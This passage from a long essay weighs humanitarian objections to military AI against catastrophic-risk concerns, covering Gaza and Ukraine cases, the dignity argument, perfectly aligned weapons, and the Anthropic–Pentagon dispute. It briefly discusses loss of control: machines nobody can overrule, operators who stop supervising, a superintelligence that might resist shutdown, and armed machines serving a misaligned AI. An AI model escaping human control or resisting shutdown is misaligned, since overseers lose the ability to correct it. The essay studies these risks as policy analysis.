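No survivor has become as prominent in the debate about military AI. Lawyers and campaigners have often spoken on survivors' behalf. For example, Dima Samaro, a Palestinian lawyer who directs Skyline International for Human Rights, described Gaza as a testing ground in *The lesson from Gaza is clear*, an interview with the civil society alliance CIVICUS.

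Global Issues' *The Lesson from Gaza Is Clear* (2025), a reprint of the interview, includes accounts that Samaro passed on from residents. People in the Nuseirat refugee camp said they had heard infants and women crying before Israeli quadcopters opened fire on those who went to help. Civilians whom the army ordered south had to go through facial recognition and biometric scans at checkpoints, and Samaro says constant scanning leaves people feeling hunted. These accounts are second-hand, none concerns Lavender or the Gospel, and a pilot may have been flying the quadcopters. They are evidence of how people experience a war full of sensors and drones, but not of what targeting software did.

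A farmer who steps on a mine knows what hurt him, but a woman who survives the bombing of her home in Gaza cannot know whether the Lavender program marked the man next door, an informant named him, or the bomb missed another target. She can testify to the harm but not to AI's part in it. This helps explain why the best-known testimony about AI targeting in Gaza comes from Israeli officers who used the programs rather than from the people they bombed.

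The evidence is better for three deaths in Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, gives Ukrainian specialists' reasons for thinking the drone was autonomous. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but had no antennas for contact with an operator. The specialists said that code on one of the computers showed what kinds of target the drone could recognise.

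The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. The reporters photographed the wreckage of other drones, not the one that killed the three people, though Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its hardware. The drone that killed them was apparently searching for propane tanks but hit none, because it failed to get around a building on the way. A remotely piloted drone could have failed in the same way, though its pilot might have seen the people and turned away.

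In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) uses this case to explain why victims may get no justice. The operators selected "a target category, not a victim", whereas international criminal law requires intent tied to a particular attack. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to convict a commander whose drone killed people unforeseeably while nobody was monitoring it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that use such weapons and liability for the companies that build them, which the experts' draft in Geneva does not include.

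Victim assistance would avoid some of this difficulty. Under a clause like Article 5 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the three families would qualify because the weapon killed their relatives, whatever anyone intended. Article 5 also forbids governments from favouring cluster munition victims over people with the same needs who were injured in other ways. If states copied that rule, the woman in Gaza could get help without proving that a program had picked out her neighbour. But the first duty to help the Zaporizhzhia families would fall on Ukraine, and Russia could ignore the clause by staying out of the treaty.

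### People as data

Lavender is an example of what campaigners call digital dehumanisation. An officer could approve an attack on someone because of a score, knowing nothing else about him except that he was a man.

Stop Killer Robots told the UN in May 2025 that an autonomous weapon senses "a collection of data points" rather than seeing a human being. It said this wrongs "civilian and military victims alike", so the complaint is about dignity and would apply even if every target were a combatant. The campaign added that biased data would put already marginalised people at greater risk. In June 2026 the Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026) also described decision-support systems as dehumanising, telling states in Geneva that military AI was already having this effect on civilians in current wars.

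But armies treated people this way before they had AI. An artillery crew that shells a map square knows less about the people in it than Lavender's operators knew about the people on their list. In Pakistan, American officials approved "signature strikes" on people whose names they did not know but whose behaviour resembled that of militants. Software makes it easy to assess 2.3 million people like this at once. Campaigners can reasonably object to this change of scale without claiming that the practice is new.

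Treating people as numbers is not always dehumanising. An official who plans a vaccination programme also reduces people to data, but does so to keep them alive. The campaign's definition covers only uses of data that harm the people concerned.

### Who lives in the laboratory

Acheson argues that military AI shifts risk onto the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. In WILPF's submission, Acheson writes that these countries do not develop or use AI weapons but are already becoming the places where others test and deploy them. The joint statement published by Amnesty International similarly says that Palestine is, not for the first time, "a laboratory" for dehumanising methods of warfare.

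Gaza fits the argument well, as does Libya, where a UN panel reported the autonomous use of a Turkish drone. An appeal to humanity, by contrast, can lead an audience to picture victims like themselves, as in the Future of Life Institute's film *Slaughterbots*, where the people who die are American politicians and students.

However, the argument is too sweeping as a claim about geography. India makes its own loitering munitions, and Iran exports attack drones. Russia and Ukraine are both experimenting in Ukraine, which is in Europe. According to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, while Ukraine is running its own trials in Crimea.

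Lack of consent explains the complaint about weapons testing better than location does. Ukraine's elected government chose to test new weapons in its own defence, whereas nobody asked the people of Gaza or Zaporizhzhia whether a foreign army could try its software on them. Some of them may also be least able to object afterwards, because they have no state strong enough to demand an investigation. If the complaint rests on consent, it applies as much to a poor neighbourhood in a rich country as to a poor country. This is close to Acheson's view that the rich will also use this technology against the poor at home.

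### A disaster with no survivors

After an extinction, there would be no survivors to address a conference, claim redress or receive artificial limbs. Humanitarian disarmament relies on listening to survivors and repairing harm, so it cannot use most of its methods against extinction. Only a ban or some other precaution could help.

The word "humanity" can also obscure how unequal people's present risks are. A child in Gaza is more likely to die in an air strike next week than a software engineer in San Francisco, though both may face the same chance of dying because of superintelligence. A policy that treats them simply as members of the same species will not account for this difference.

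Catastrophic-risk advocates have two good replies to the charge that they care about nobody in particular. First, an AI that killed everyone would kill identifiable people, including children in Gaza and landmine survivors. Second, humanitarian campaigners also try to prevent harm before it has victims, as they did with blinding lasers and autonomous weapons.

These replies establish that the potential victims of extinction count, but not that anyone has consulted them. An organisation in California can be right about everyone's interest in staying alive and still never ask people in Gaza what risks they would accept or what they want governments to do first. It could answer that part of the objection by giving such people a say in its priorities, without giving up its belief in the risk.

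### Comparing 82,000 expected lives with 72,000 deaths

An expected-value calculation measures both concerns in lives saved. Suppose a new safety test would cut the chance of AI killing all 8.2 billion people alive by one in 100,000, for example from 1 percent to 0.999 percent. Multiplying that reduction by the population gives 82,000 expected lives saved. The joint statement published by Amnesty International in June 2026 says that Israel's attacks on Gaza had killed at least 72,000 Palestinians, including many whose deaths had no known link to AI. By this calculation, the tiny reduction in risk would be worth more than preventing all of those deaths.

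#### The probability

Loi and colleagues reject the first number in the calculation. They distinguish probabilities that people can observe as frequencies, such as the results of coin flips, from the personal judgements that researchers collect when they ask experts about superintelligence. Multiplying such a judgement by 8.2 billion makes it look more exact than it is. Small changes in the guess lead to very different answers:

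| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 |
| 1 in 114,000 | about 72,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 820 |

Nobody can tell whether a safety test cuts the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 or one in 10 million, so the comparison with Gaza could go either way. Advocates of the existential-risk framing can fairly reply that governments also have to make decisions about nuclear war without a reliable estimate of its frequency, and that the danger exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. This is a reason to take precautions against extinction, but not to trust a ranking that depends on the difference between one in 100,000 and one in 114,000.

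Loi and colleagues also think such calculations omit dangers that are harder to model. They suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, making it harder for countries to cooperate on existential threats. If they are right, stopping abuses in war would also reduce the risk of extinction. They present this as a possibility that needs more research, and nobody has estimated the size of the effect.

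#### Adding lives together

The multiplication also assumes that many small reductions in risk add up to something as important as saving people who would otherwise certainly die. Philosophers call this the problem of identified and statistical lives. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic example in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). The public will send money to save one sick girl, but few people are moved by news that a hospital's decline will cause slightly more deaths. The girl's life is identified, while the lives lost at the hospital are statistical because nobody knows in advance whose they will be.

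People's stronger response to identified victims may reflect sympathy rather than morality. In an experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, published in 2007, people who could donate up to $5 gave an average of $2.38 after reading about a hungry girl named Rokia, but $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger affecting millions. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 and found no such difference, which makes the effect less certain. Even a reliable effect would not show that Rokia mattered more than the other hungry people.

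Some philosophers nevertheless defend giving priority to the person in certain danger. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), judges a policy by how it affects each individual's prospects, without adding up the effects across people. On a strict version of this view, someone trapped under a bombed house has a very strong claim to rescue. Each of the world's 8.2 billion people has only a claim to have their risk of death reduced by one in 100,000, and no number of such claims can outweigh the trapped person's.

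Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve disagree, arguing that people should decide as they would with full information. If road repairs will save 100 drivers, an all-knowing official could list their names. Each driver would then have as strong a claim as the person under the house, and it seems arbitrary to ignore those claims only because a real official doesn't yet know who the drivers are.

Their argument works well for road deaths but less well for extinction. If everyone's risk fell by one in 100,000 and the risks were independent, as they roughly are on the roads, the number of people saved would almost certainly be between 81,000 and 83,000. With extinction, either everyone dies or no one does, so the safety test has a one in 100,000 chance of saving all 8.2 billion people and otherwise makes no difference. Officials know that some people will die on the roads but not who, whereas everyone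 knows who would die in an extinction but not whether it will happen. An all-knowing official would therefore most likely find the list empty, and would very occasionally find everyone's name on it.

Speaking of 82,000 statistical people waiting for rescue is therefore misleading. Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths will regard the two cases as equal. A more cautious person might put extra weight on avoiding a disaster from which nobody could recover, and so favour the safety test. But neither can accuse the person who digs in the rubble of ignoring 82,000 deaths that will otherwise occur.

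The preference for identified people does not always favour the disarmament side either. A treaty on autonomous weapons would come too late for the 72,000 people killed in Gaza and would mainly protect people who have not yet been attacked and cannot yet be identified. Its supporters therefore also have to give weight to statistical lives.

#### Rights and debts

Some critics think it is a mistake to weigh identified victims against humanity as a whole. Loi and colleagues defend rights against this kind of calculation, and they also deny that moral worth is a quantity that can grow large enough to outweigh duties to people living now.

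This is persuasive when someone proposes to harm people for the sake of a larger number. In *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate* (Boyle, 2023), the former longtermist Émile Torres warns that a vision of near-infinite future value can seem to justify any means. Boyle's example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence. In March 2023, someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could die to prevent it, and he replied that there need only be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population". He later deleted the post. Letting almost 8.2 billion people die so that a few can repopulate the planet makes sense only if future generations outweigh nearly everyone alive today, and most people who have signed warnings about extinction have not endorsed anything like that.

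Rights give less guidance on an ordinary choice between good causes. A donor who pays for research on loss of control does not violate the rights of anyone in Gaza. But the army that bombed a family by mistake owes that family an explanation and some form of redress, much as a driver who breaks a neighbour's wall owes the neighbour a new one and can't give the money to flood defences instead. Outsiders can use expected value to decide where to send help, but it doesn't release those who caused the harm from what they owe.

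### Hiroshima survivors and a warning for everyone

The campaign against nuclear weapons has combined survivors' testimony with a warning about everyone's future. Setsuko Thurlow was 13 when the United States bombed Hiroshima. At 94, she told the first review conference of the nuclear ban treaty in New York on 30 November 2026 that nuclear-armed states "keep the world as their hostage, leading us to potential annihilation" (*Hibakusha Calls for Continued Efforts for N-Arms Abolition*, 2026). Three days later Kati Juva, a neurologist and co-president of IPPNW, an international physicians' movement against nuclear war, opened a speech to the conference by discussing what medicine does when there is no cure (IPPNW, 2026). Doctors usually turn to prevention in such cases, and prevention is also the only possible response to extinction.

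Governments at the nuclear ban treaty's first review conference issued a general warning and still addressed the needs of victims. Their closing declaration called nuclear weapons a threat "to the security of every state", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help people harmed by the use and testing of the weapons (Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026)). They put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so the governments that used and tested the weapons have accepted none of its duties. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to assist victims and remediate affected territory* finds that in most cases affected communities have received inadequate support.

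The nuclear campaign therefore shows that advocates can speak for particular victims and for humanity at once. Beatrice Fihn, who used to lead it, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence and seems to see a parallel with AI. But Thurlow warns about the same kind of weapon that she remembers from Hiroshima. Blast, heat and radiation killed people there and would kill people in a larger war. Whether such a war could kill everyone depends on less certain estimates of smoke, climate and harvests, but scientists have evidence from two destroyed cities and more than 2,000 test explosions. Eliminating the warheads would remove both the danger of another Hiroshima and the danger to humanity as a whole.

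Military AI currently has no such connection to superintelligence. Lavender ranks phone users, while the feared superintelligence would outwit its developers. A parent from Minab can describe what a missile does to a school but has no special knowledge of whether a machine would resist being switched off. Banning either Lavender or superintelligence would not stop people from building or using the other.

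Both camps may learn more from the Israeli officers than from the survivors. B.'s account of his hasty approvals is testimony about how people under pressure stop supervising a machine, and it should worry anyone who expects human overseers to prevent a loss of control.

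## Would a perfectly aligned military AI answer the humanitarian objection?

Much of the research on preventing loss of control is about alignment. Suppose developers solved alignment completely and sold the result to an army as an autonomous weapon. The weapon never breaks down, nobody can hack it, and it always does exactly what its makers aligned it to do. It has excellent sensors but does not know everything, so it can still mistake a fighter's brother for the fighter if the two look alike.

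Whether campaigners would still have reason to object depends on what the makers aligned the weapon with:

- An obedient weapon does whatever its operator orders.
- A lawful weapon carries out an order only if international humanitarian law permits the attack.
- A moral weapon attacks only when attacking is right, by whatever moral standard turns out to be correct.

Nobody knows how to build the moral weapon, because people disagree about morality, but imagining it shows how much complete success could achieve.

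### Six objections to the perfect weapon

| Objection | Obedient weapon | Lawful weapon | Moral weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may kill the wrong person | Only malfunctions disappear | Careless attacks disappear too | Careless attacks disappear too |
| Nobody answers for a death | Mostly removed | Remains for honest mistakes | Remains for honest mistakes |
| Killing by machine violates dignity | Remains | Remains | Removed, perhaps because it never attacks people |
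| It has no mercy | Remains | Remains | Removed, at least in what it does |
| It makes war easier to start | Remains | Remains | Removed, if it refuses to fight unjust wars |
| A few people could kill many | Gets worse | Partly removed | Removed |

Perfect obedience does little to prevent misidentification. If an officer puts a baker on the target list by mistake, the obedient weapon finds and kills the baker. The lawful weapon has to be more careful, because the law requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, saw a possible advantage for machines here. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) describes a soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter and may shoot out of an instinct to survive. A robot could move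 closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. Honest mistakes would remain even with moral alignment, because a machine with sound moral values can still mistake one person for another.

The usual worry about accountability is that programmers, manufacturers, commanders and politicians could all blame one another when a weapon does something nobody intended. This problem rarely arises with an obedient weapon, because it does what the commander ordered. It could still arise when the order names a category of target, as with the drone in Zaporizhzhia. The problem is somewhat worse with the lawful weapon, which judges for itself whether an attack is lawful, so when it is wrong, no person made that judgement. Heyns suggested legal remedies, such as assigning responsibility in advance and reviewing recordings of every killing. States could adopt these without any progress in alignment.

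Mercy matters when a soldier holds back from a lawful attack. In *Autonomous Weapons in Armed Conflict and the Right to a Dignified Life*, Heyns (2017) gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a damaged American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. An obedient weapon with orders to attack bombers would have fired, and so would a lawful one, because the law of war permits such an attack. A moral weapon would have spared the crew if sparing them was right, though it might have concluded that they would soon return to bomb more cities.

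Heyns also feared that governments would go to war more readily if they could send machines instead of their own citizens. Making the weapons comply with international humanitarian law would not solve this problem, because that law governs how armies fight, while other rules govern whether they may start a war. A government could still use a compliant weapon in an illegal invasion. If machines halved the civilian deaths in each war but governments fought three times as many wars, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

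Perfect obedience makes mass killing easier, because a dictator who wants a massacre normally needs many people willing to shoot, and some may refuse. Heyns cited the observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. A weapon programmed to follow only the law of war would refuse to massacre civilians in wartime, but it would lack the right rules for policing demonstrators, which is governed by stricter human rights law. A moral weapon would refuse in both cases. But a dictator would buy the obedient model, so one manufacturer's success in building a moral weapon would not protect people from a dictator who bought from another.

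### The dignity argument, premise by premise

Heyns and the American philosopher Peter Asaro hold that autonomous weapons wrong the people they kill even when they work perfectly. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person whom soldiers may lawfully kill still has a right to dignity.
2. Respecting that right means treating the person as a separate and irreplaceable individual, so a human being must consider whether this killing is necessary.
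3. Nobody may hand that decision to a machine.
4. People who program or activate a fully autonomous weapon decide in advance and in the abstract, without knowing the circumstances in which it will kill.
5. Such a weapon therefore violates the dignity of the people it kills, however accurate it is.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Soldiers may shoot an enemy but may not torture him, so he evidently keeps some rights.

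For the second, Heyns compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers think a legislature violates the right to life if it orders judges to sentence to death everyone convicted of a certain crime, because it has ruled on cases that nobody has yet heard. He also cites a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner. Both comparisons are imperfect. A condemned prisoner is no longer dangerous and the judge has plenty of time, whereas an enemy soldier may be about to shoot. The German case concerned innocent passengers, whereas Heyns wants to protect the dignity of fighters as well.

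The third premise is Asaro's. As Heyns explains it, people have no authority to use lethal force without applying their minds, and they cannot delegate a power they do not have. Asaro finds this requirement implicit in the law of war, though no treaty states it. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller objects that autonomous weapons "do not 'decide' at all" and only carry out rules that people have programmed. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete, because developers train these systems on data and cannot write out every rule. They quote the lawyer Thompson Chengeta, who argues that people who design a machine to make all the critical decisions have delegated legal and ethical judgement to it. Renic and Schwarz continued the dispute with Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025).

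The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because it seems to condemn ordinary weapons too. A gunner who shells a distant trench does not consider each soldier in it. Heyns avoids this result by requiring human deliberation somewhere in the process leading to an attack, but not before every shot. He would allow some autonomous weapons. In his example, a commander sends a machine into a building to find and attack a particular enemy leader, and it strikes soon afterwards. The commander has chosen the person, the place and roughly the time, so Heyns thinks a human could still be in meaningful control.

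Heyns's argument therefore depends on how far ahead people may decide. A decision covering one building for one hour would presumably be acceptable, while one covering a whole city for a month would not, and he does not say where the limit lies. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* describes this as a general difficulty for those who want a ban. They have struggled to agree on any property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always conflicts with dignity.

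#### Critics of the argument

Part of the difficulty is the word "dignity", which Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls "an integrative and open concept". Such a concept can cover wrongs that nobody foresaw, but people can agree that dignity matters and still disagree about whether a machine violates it. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that many people find killing by machine grotesque, but observe that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much to a soldier whether a person or a machine kills him. The ethicist Bernhard Koch asks whether a weapon that killed at once might be better for dignity than imprecise weapons, which have left many soldiers to die slowly and in misery.

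Jeremy Moses, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, objects to the whole line of thought. In Salon's *Experts alarmed over AI in military as Gaza turns into “testing ground”*, he says that autonomous weapons are "no more dehumanizing" than any other weapon. He argues that people dehumanise an enemy before they deploy any weapon and would have their justification ready whether they used a missile, a bayonet or a robot. In his view, responsibility always lies with whoever decides to use the weapon. He also turns the distraction argument against people who campaign on killer robots, because he calls the ethical debate about these weapons a distraction from the decision to go to war and from the arms industry's wish to show that its products work in battle.

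Moses is probably right that a government usually decides whom it may kill before it chooses a weapon. But the way an army kills can change how its members see the enemy. Renic and Schwarz quote an American intelligence source who said that analysts in the drone programme thought of a target as a "selector", a piece of data to follow, and stopped using the person's name. According to the source, this dehumanised people before anyone had asked whether killing them was legitimate. Human pilots flew those drones, so the example suggests that treating people as data can have this effect even without autonomous weapons.

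If the dignity argument is sound, a moral weapon would refuse to attack people on its own judgement, so an army could use it only against objects. Otherwise, dignity was never a good reason to object. Heyns writes that machines should not have power over life and death because they "lack morality and mortality". A moral weapon has morality by definition but still cannot die, and Heyns does not say whether morality alone would be enough.

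### Arkin's better soldier and the history of cold killing

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could behave better than soldiers because they don't feel the anger, fear and desire for revenge that lead people to commit war crimes. They also don't need to protect themselves. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would make a robot comply with international humanitarian law. A robot whose governor worked perfectly would be a lawful weapon. *War criminality* (2022), a paper by the British disarmament group Article 36, quotes Paul Scharre's summary of Arkin's view, that someone could program such weapons "to never break the laws of war".

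Heyns accepted much of this. He wrote that robots do not rape and would not torture civilians unless someone programmed them to, and that they could leave a digital record of what they did. Renic and Schwarz cite research on human error by Larry Lewis, which found that people misidentifying targets caused close to half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. That leaves much room for improvement, but it doesn't show that a machine given the same pictures would have done better.

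Renic and Schwarz answer that rage is only one source of atrocity. Some of the worst killing in history was calm and well organised. In Vietnam, US defence secretary Robert McNamara managed the war by numbers, chiefly the count of enemies killed by American troops. Soldiers came to treat anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a possible enemy. An American medic recalled that the body count gave soldiers an incentive to kill.

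To explain how decent people take part in such killing, Renic and Schwarz use three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman identified in 1973. Authorization means that someone in authority approves the violence, so subordinates stop asking whether it is right. Routinization divides the work into small technical tasks, so nobody has to think about the result. Dehumanization excludes the victims from the group that moral rules protect. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons intensify all three, because operators defer to the computer, each person handles only part of the work, and the software classifies people as objects. They say that killing with autonomous weapons is not morally equivalent to twentieth-century genocides.

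Renic and Schwarz's history is a good argument against a weapon that obeys its commanders. If McNamara's commanders had owned thousands of such weapons, the body count would have been higher, and no soldier could have refused to add to it. The history is less persuasive against a weapon that follows the law, which would not have classified a farmer as a fighter because of his hat. Renic and Schwarz would reply that no such weapon can exist, because war is too ambiguous for anyone to reduce its moral limits to a procedure. They may well be right, but that is a prediction about engineering, and the thought experiment assumes the engineering has succeeded.

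Another part of Renic and Schwarz's case holds even if the weapon is perfectly aligned. A commander who relied for years on a weapon that was almost always right might stop thinking at all about whether to kill. Renic and Schwarz concede that human soldiers constantly fall short of moral standards, but they object that machines lack the capacity to meet them. Arkin therefore cannot answer them just by showing that machines make fewer errors.

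### Four hard cases

Suppose a commander permits up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter, as officers say the Israeli army did in Gaza. The obedient weapon would follow this rule exactly, bombing a house with 20 neighbours inside and sparing one with 21. Every death would be within the commander's instructions, so there would be no alignment failure to fix. The lawful weapon ought to refuse, but the rule of proportionality contains no number. It forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and Heyns notes that lawyers explain it with phrases such as "common sense" and "good faith". Someone would have to specify how much a junior fighter's death is worth. The government that buys the weapon will probably want to make that choice, and two governments could own lawful weapons that would treat the same house differently.

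A machine that refused unlawful orders would be a humanitarian gain. Soldiers are supposed to refuse clearly criminal orders, but many obey. If every copy of the machine refused to carry out a massacre, a general could not turn to a more willing unit. But if the general can overrule the machine, he can still make it carry out the massacre. If nobody can overrule it, the army has armed machines that it cannot fully direct, and any mistake in how they interpret the law will appear in every copy at once. Even a machine that always refused correctly would still kill lawful targets, so it would not satisfy anyone who accepts the dignity argument.

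An autonomous weapon that attacks only missiles does not raise the dignity problem, because a missile has no dignity. This suggests that the dignity argument is an argument against machines that target people. Campaigners' demands reflect this. Article 36 would prohibit weapons that target people directly, and Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* also calls for a ban on systems designed or used to target humans. Few existing defences attack only missiles, however. The American navy's Phalanx gun can also engage aircraft, which may have people aboard.

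The hardest case for Heyns is a civilian who is more likely to survive if the machine fights. If human soldiers would kill 20 civilians by mistake in a village of 1,000 people and a lawful autonomous weapon would kill five, using the weapon would reduce each villager's risk of death from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and banning it would lead to 15 more deaths. Heyns admits that a ban could lead to more deaths, perhaps a great many, but he accepts that consequence. He argues that human rights lawyers oppose torture even if it would save people, because the right to life protects a dignified life and not just biological survival.

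This reply is unconvincing from the villagers' point of view. Torture sacrifices one person's dignity for other people's safety, whereas the villagers would give up their own safety, partly to protect the dignity of enemy fighters. Most of them would surely choose the machine, and a campaign that claims to put civilians first should hesitate to overrule them. Asaro's better answer is that a machine so good at recognising civilians should advise a soldier, who would make the decision. If the two together killed only five villagers, a ban on full autonomy would cause no extra deaths among them. The ban would conflict with protecting civilians only where a person would be too slow, would ignore good advice or could not stay in contact with the weapon.

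Heyns also argues that lawmakers must consider everyone who will own a weapon, not just its best user. He points out that a careful army could lay antipersonnel mines lawfully in a particular place, but that the risk of abuse elsewhere is great enough to justify banning them all. Humanitarian disarmament has usually followed this reasoning. A single excellent weapon would therefore not refute the case for a treaty, though the weapon's advocates could fairly ask for an exception.

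### Anthropic's two red lines

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon argued in public about several of these questions. The Pentagon wanted Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused two uses. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Amodei (2026) gave a different kind of reason for each refusal. He objected to mass surveillance within the United States because it is "incompatible with democratic values", and to fully autonomous weapons because today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough".

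He did not object to such weapons in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. But he said that without proper oversight they could not be relied on to exercise the judgement of professional troops, and that they needed safeguards "which don't exist today". Both reasons concern the present state of the technology and its oversight, whereas the objection to surveillance becomes more pressing as AI improves, because a better system can assemble a fuller picture of each person's life.

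The Pentagon did not accept these limits. After its deadline passed on 27 February, it designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. The designation in effect barred military contractors from doing business with the company. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic said it would challenge the designation in court. Claude was reportedly used in the bombing of Iran, which began the next day.

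Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it shared the same red lines, but the reported wording is weaker. *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, says the agreement forbids using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore has no effect where none of these requires it. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in January had apparently dropped the rule that operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Heyns had praised the Pentagon for adopting that rule in 2012. In practice, a system aligned with "any lawful use" is aligned with its owner's reading of the law, so it is hard to distinguish from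 the obedient weapon.

Critics also thought Anthropic's own limits were too narrow. In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues point out that the company's terms presumably allow mass surveillance of people in other countries, and may allow targeting systems that stop short of full autonomy. A reader of an effective altruism forum also objected to the surveillance of foreigners, asking whether Anthropic thought it fine to spy on everyone who was not American. Another reader, who also opposed mass surveillance, replied that critics often ignored the hard trade-offs the company faced. Anthropic risked a great deal of business for its two limits, but neither would protect a family in Iran from a strike that an officer had approved.

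Human Rights Watch used the dispute to urge governments meeting in Geneva to support a treaty. It argued that autonomous weapons would have difficulty telling civilians from combatants, that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for what they did, and that biased algorithms could disproportionately harm women, people of colour and people with disabilities. Two of these three complaints are about how well the machine works, so on this occasion Human Rights Watch relied on much the same kind of reason as Anthropic. But it asked for binding international rules, while Amodei's statement proposed research to make the weapons reliable. Unlike Anthropic, Human Rights Watch has also objected on grounds of dignity. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes it as saying that letting killer robots make life-or-death decisions conflicts with the "principle of human dignity".

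### Objections that expire

Suppose a company will supply an autonomous weapon only if it attacks the wrong person less than once in 1,000 attacks. Its current model errs once in 50, so the company can sincerely refuse to sell it. If a later model errs once in 2,000, the company no longer has an objection unless it gave another reason. Someone who accepts the dignity argument would object to both models equally.

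Dorsey and colleagues criticise Anthropic on these grounds. They write that its case leaves the door "relatively wide open" to the idea that the technology will one day be good enough, and that the dispute draws attention away from deeper problems with using AI to target people. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, had already warned campaigners against relying mainly on the claim that machines cannot recognise civilians, because "technological fixes" could undermine it and because it suggests that machines may kill as many soldiers as they like so long as civilians are safe. Koch explains in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics* that people who want to exclude a weapon often appeal to dignity because the appeal still holds when the technology changes.

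The dignity argument is not necessarily stronger than the reliability objection just because better technology can't answer it. No experiment could show that the dignity argument is wrong, and people who reject its premises have no reason to act on it. A general who doesn't care about an enemy's dignity may still refuse a weapon that shoots the wrong people. Better technology may not answer the reliability objection soon, either. Heyns expected machines to comply with the law in more and more cases, but left open whether they would ever judge proportionality reliably.

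Accountability depends more on legislators than on engineers. Even a weapon that errs once in 2,000 attacks will kill someone by mistake, and the victim's family will want to know who is responsible. Parliaments could settle the question by making the state liable for every such death, whether or not the weapon improves.

Reliability makes the two remaining dangers worse. A government would hesitate to start a war, or to suppress its own people, with weapons that attacked the wrong target once in every 50 attempts. It would have less reason to hesitate if the weapons always worked as intended.

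## Does battlefield autonomy lead towards loss of control over AI?

A catastrophic-risk advocate can answer much of the humanitarian critique by arguing that autonomous weapons and loss of control over AI are part of the same problem. The continuum argument holds that autonomy in today's weapons leads towards later loss of control over AI, or makes it more likely. By this reasoning, an army that lets a drone choose its own target has taken a step towards machines that nobody can stop. If the argument is sound, campaigners against killer robots and people who fear superintelligence should want many of the same rules.

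Early writers on the question were mostly trying to persuade people who already worried about catastrophe. Kyle Bogosian's *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017) urged effective altruists not to oppose autonomous weapons. Alexey Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (about 2018) noted that some people in AI safety regarded killer drones as a distraction from superintelligence, which is the distraction argument in reverse. Anthony Aguirre wrote *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020) for the Future of Life Institute because he had the impression that many effective altruists doubted the issue's importance.

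Four separate arguments share the name, and any of them could be right if the others are wrong:

- Speed: armies that compete to act first take people out of decisions until nobody can intervene.
- Habit: people get used to leaving decisions to machines, and a low standard of control becomes the accepted one.
- Force: armed machines give a misaligned AI the means to kill.
- Rehearsal: a treaty on autonomous weapons would give governments practice at controlling more powerful AI.

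### Armies that compete to act first

The argument from speed rests on the assumptions that acting sooner gives an advantage in combat and that waiting for human approval takes time. If so, an army that stops requiring approval gains an edge, and its rivals have to copy it. Eventually the fighting moves too fast for anyone to correct a mistake.

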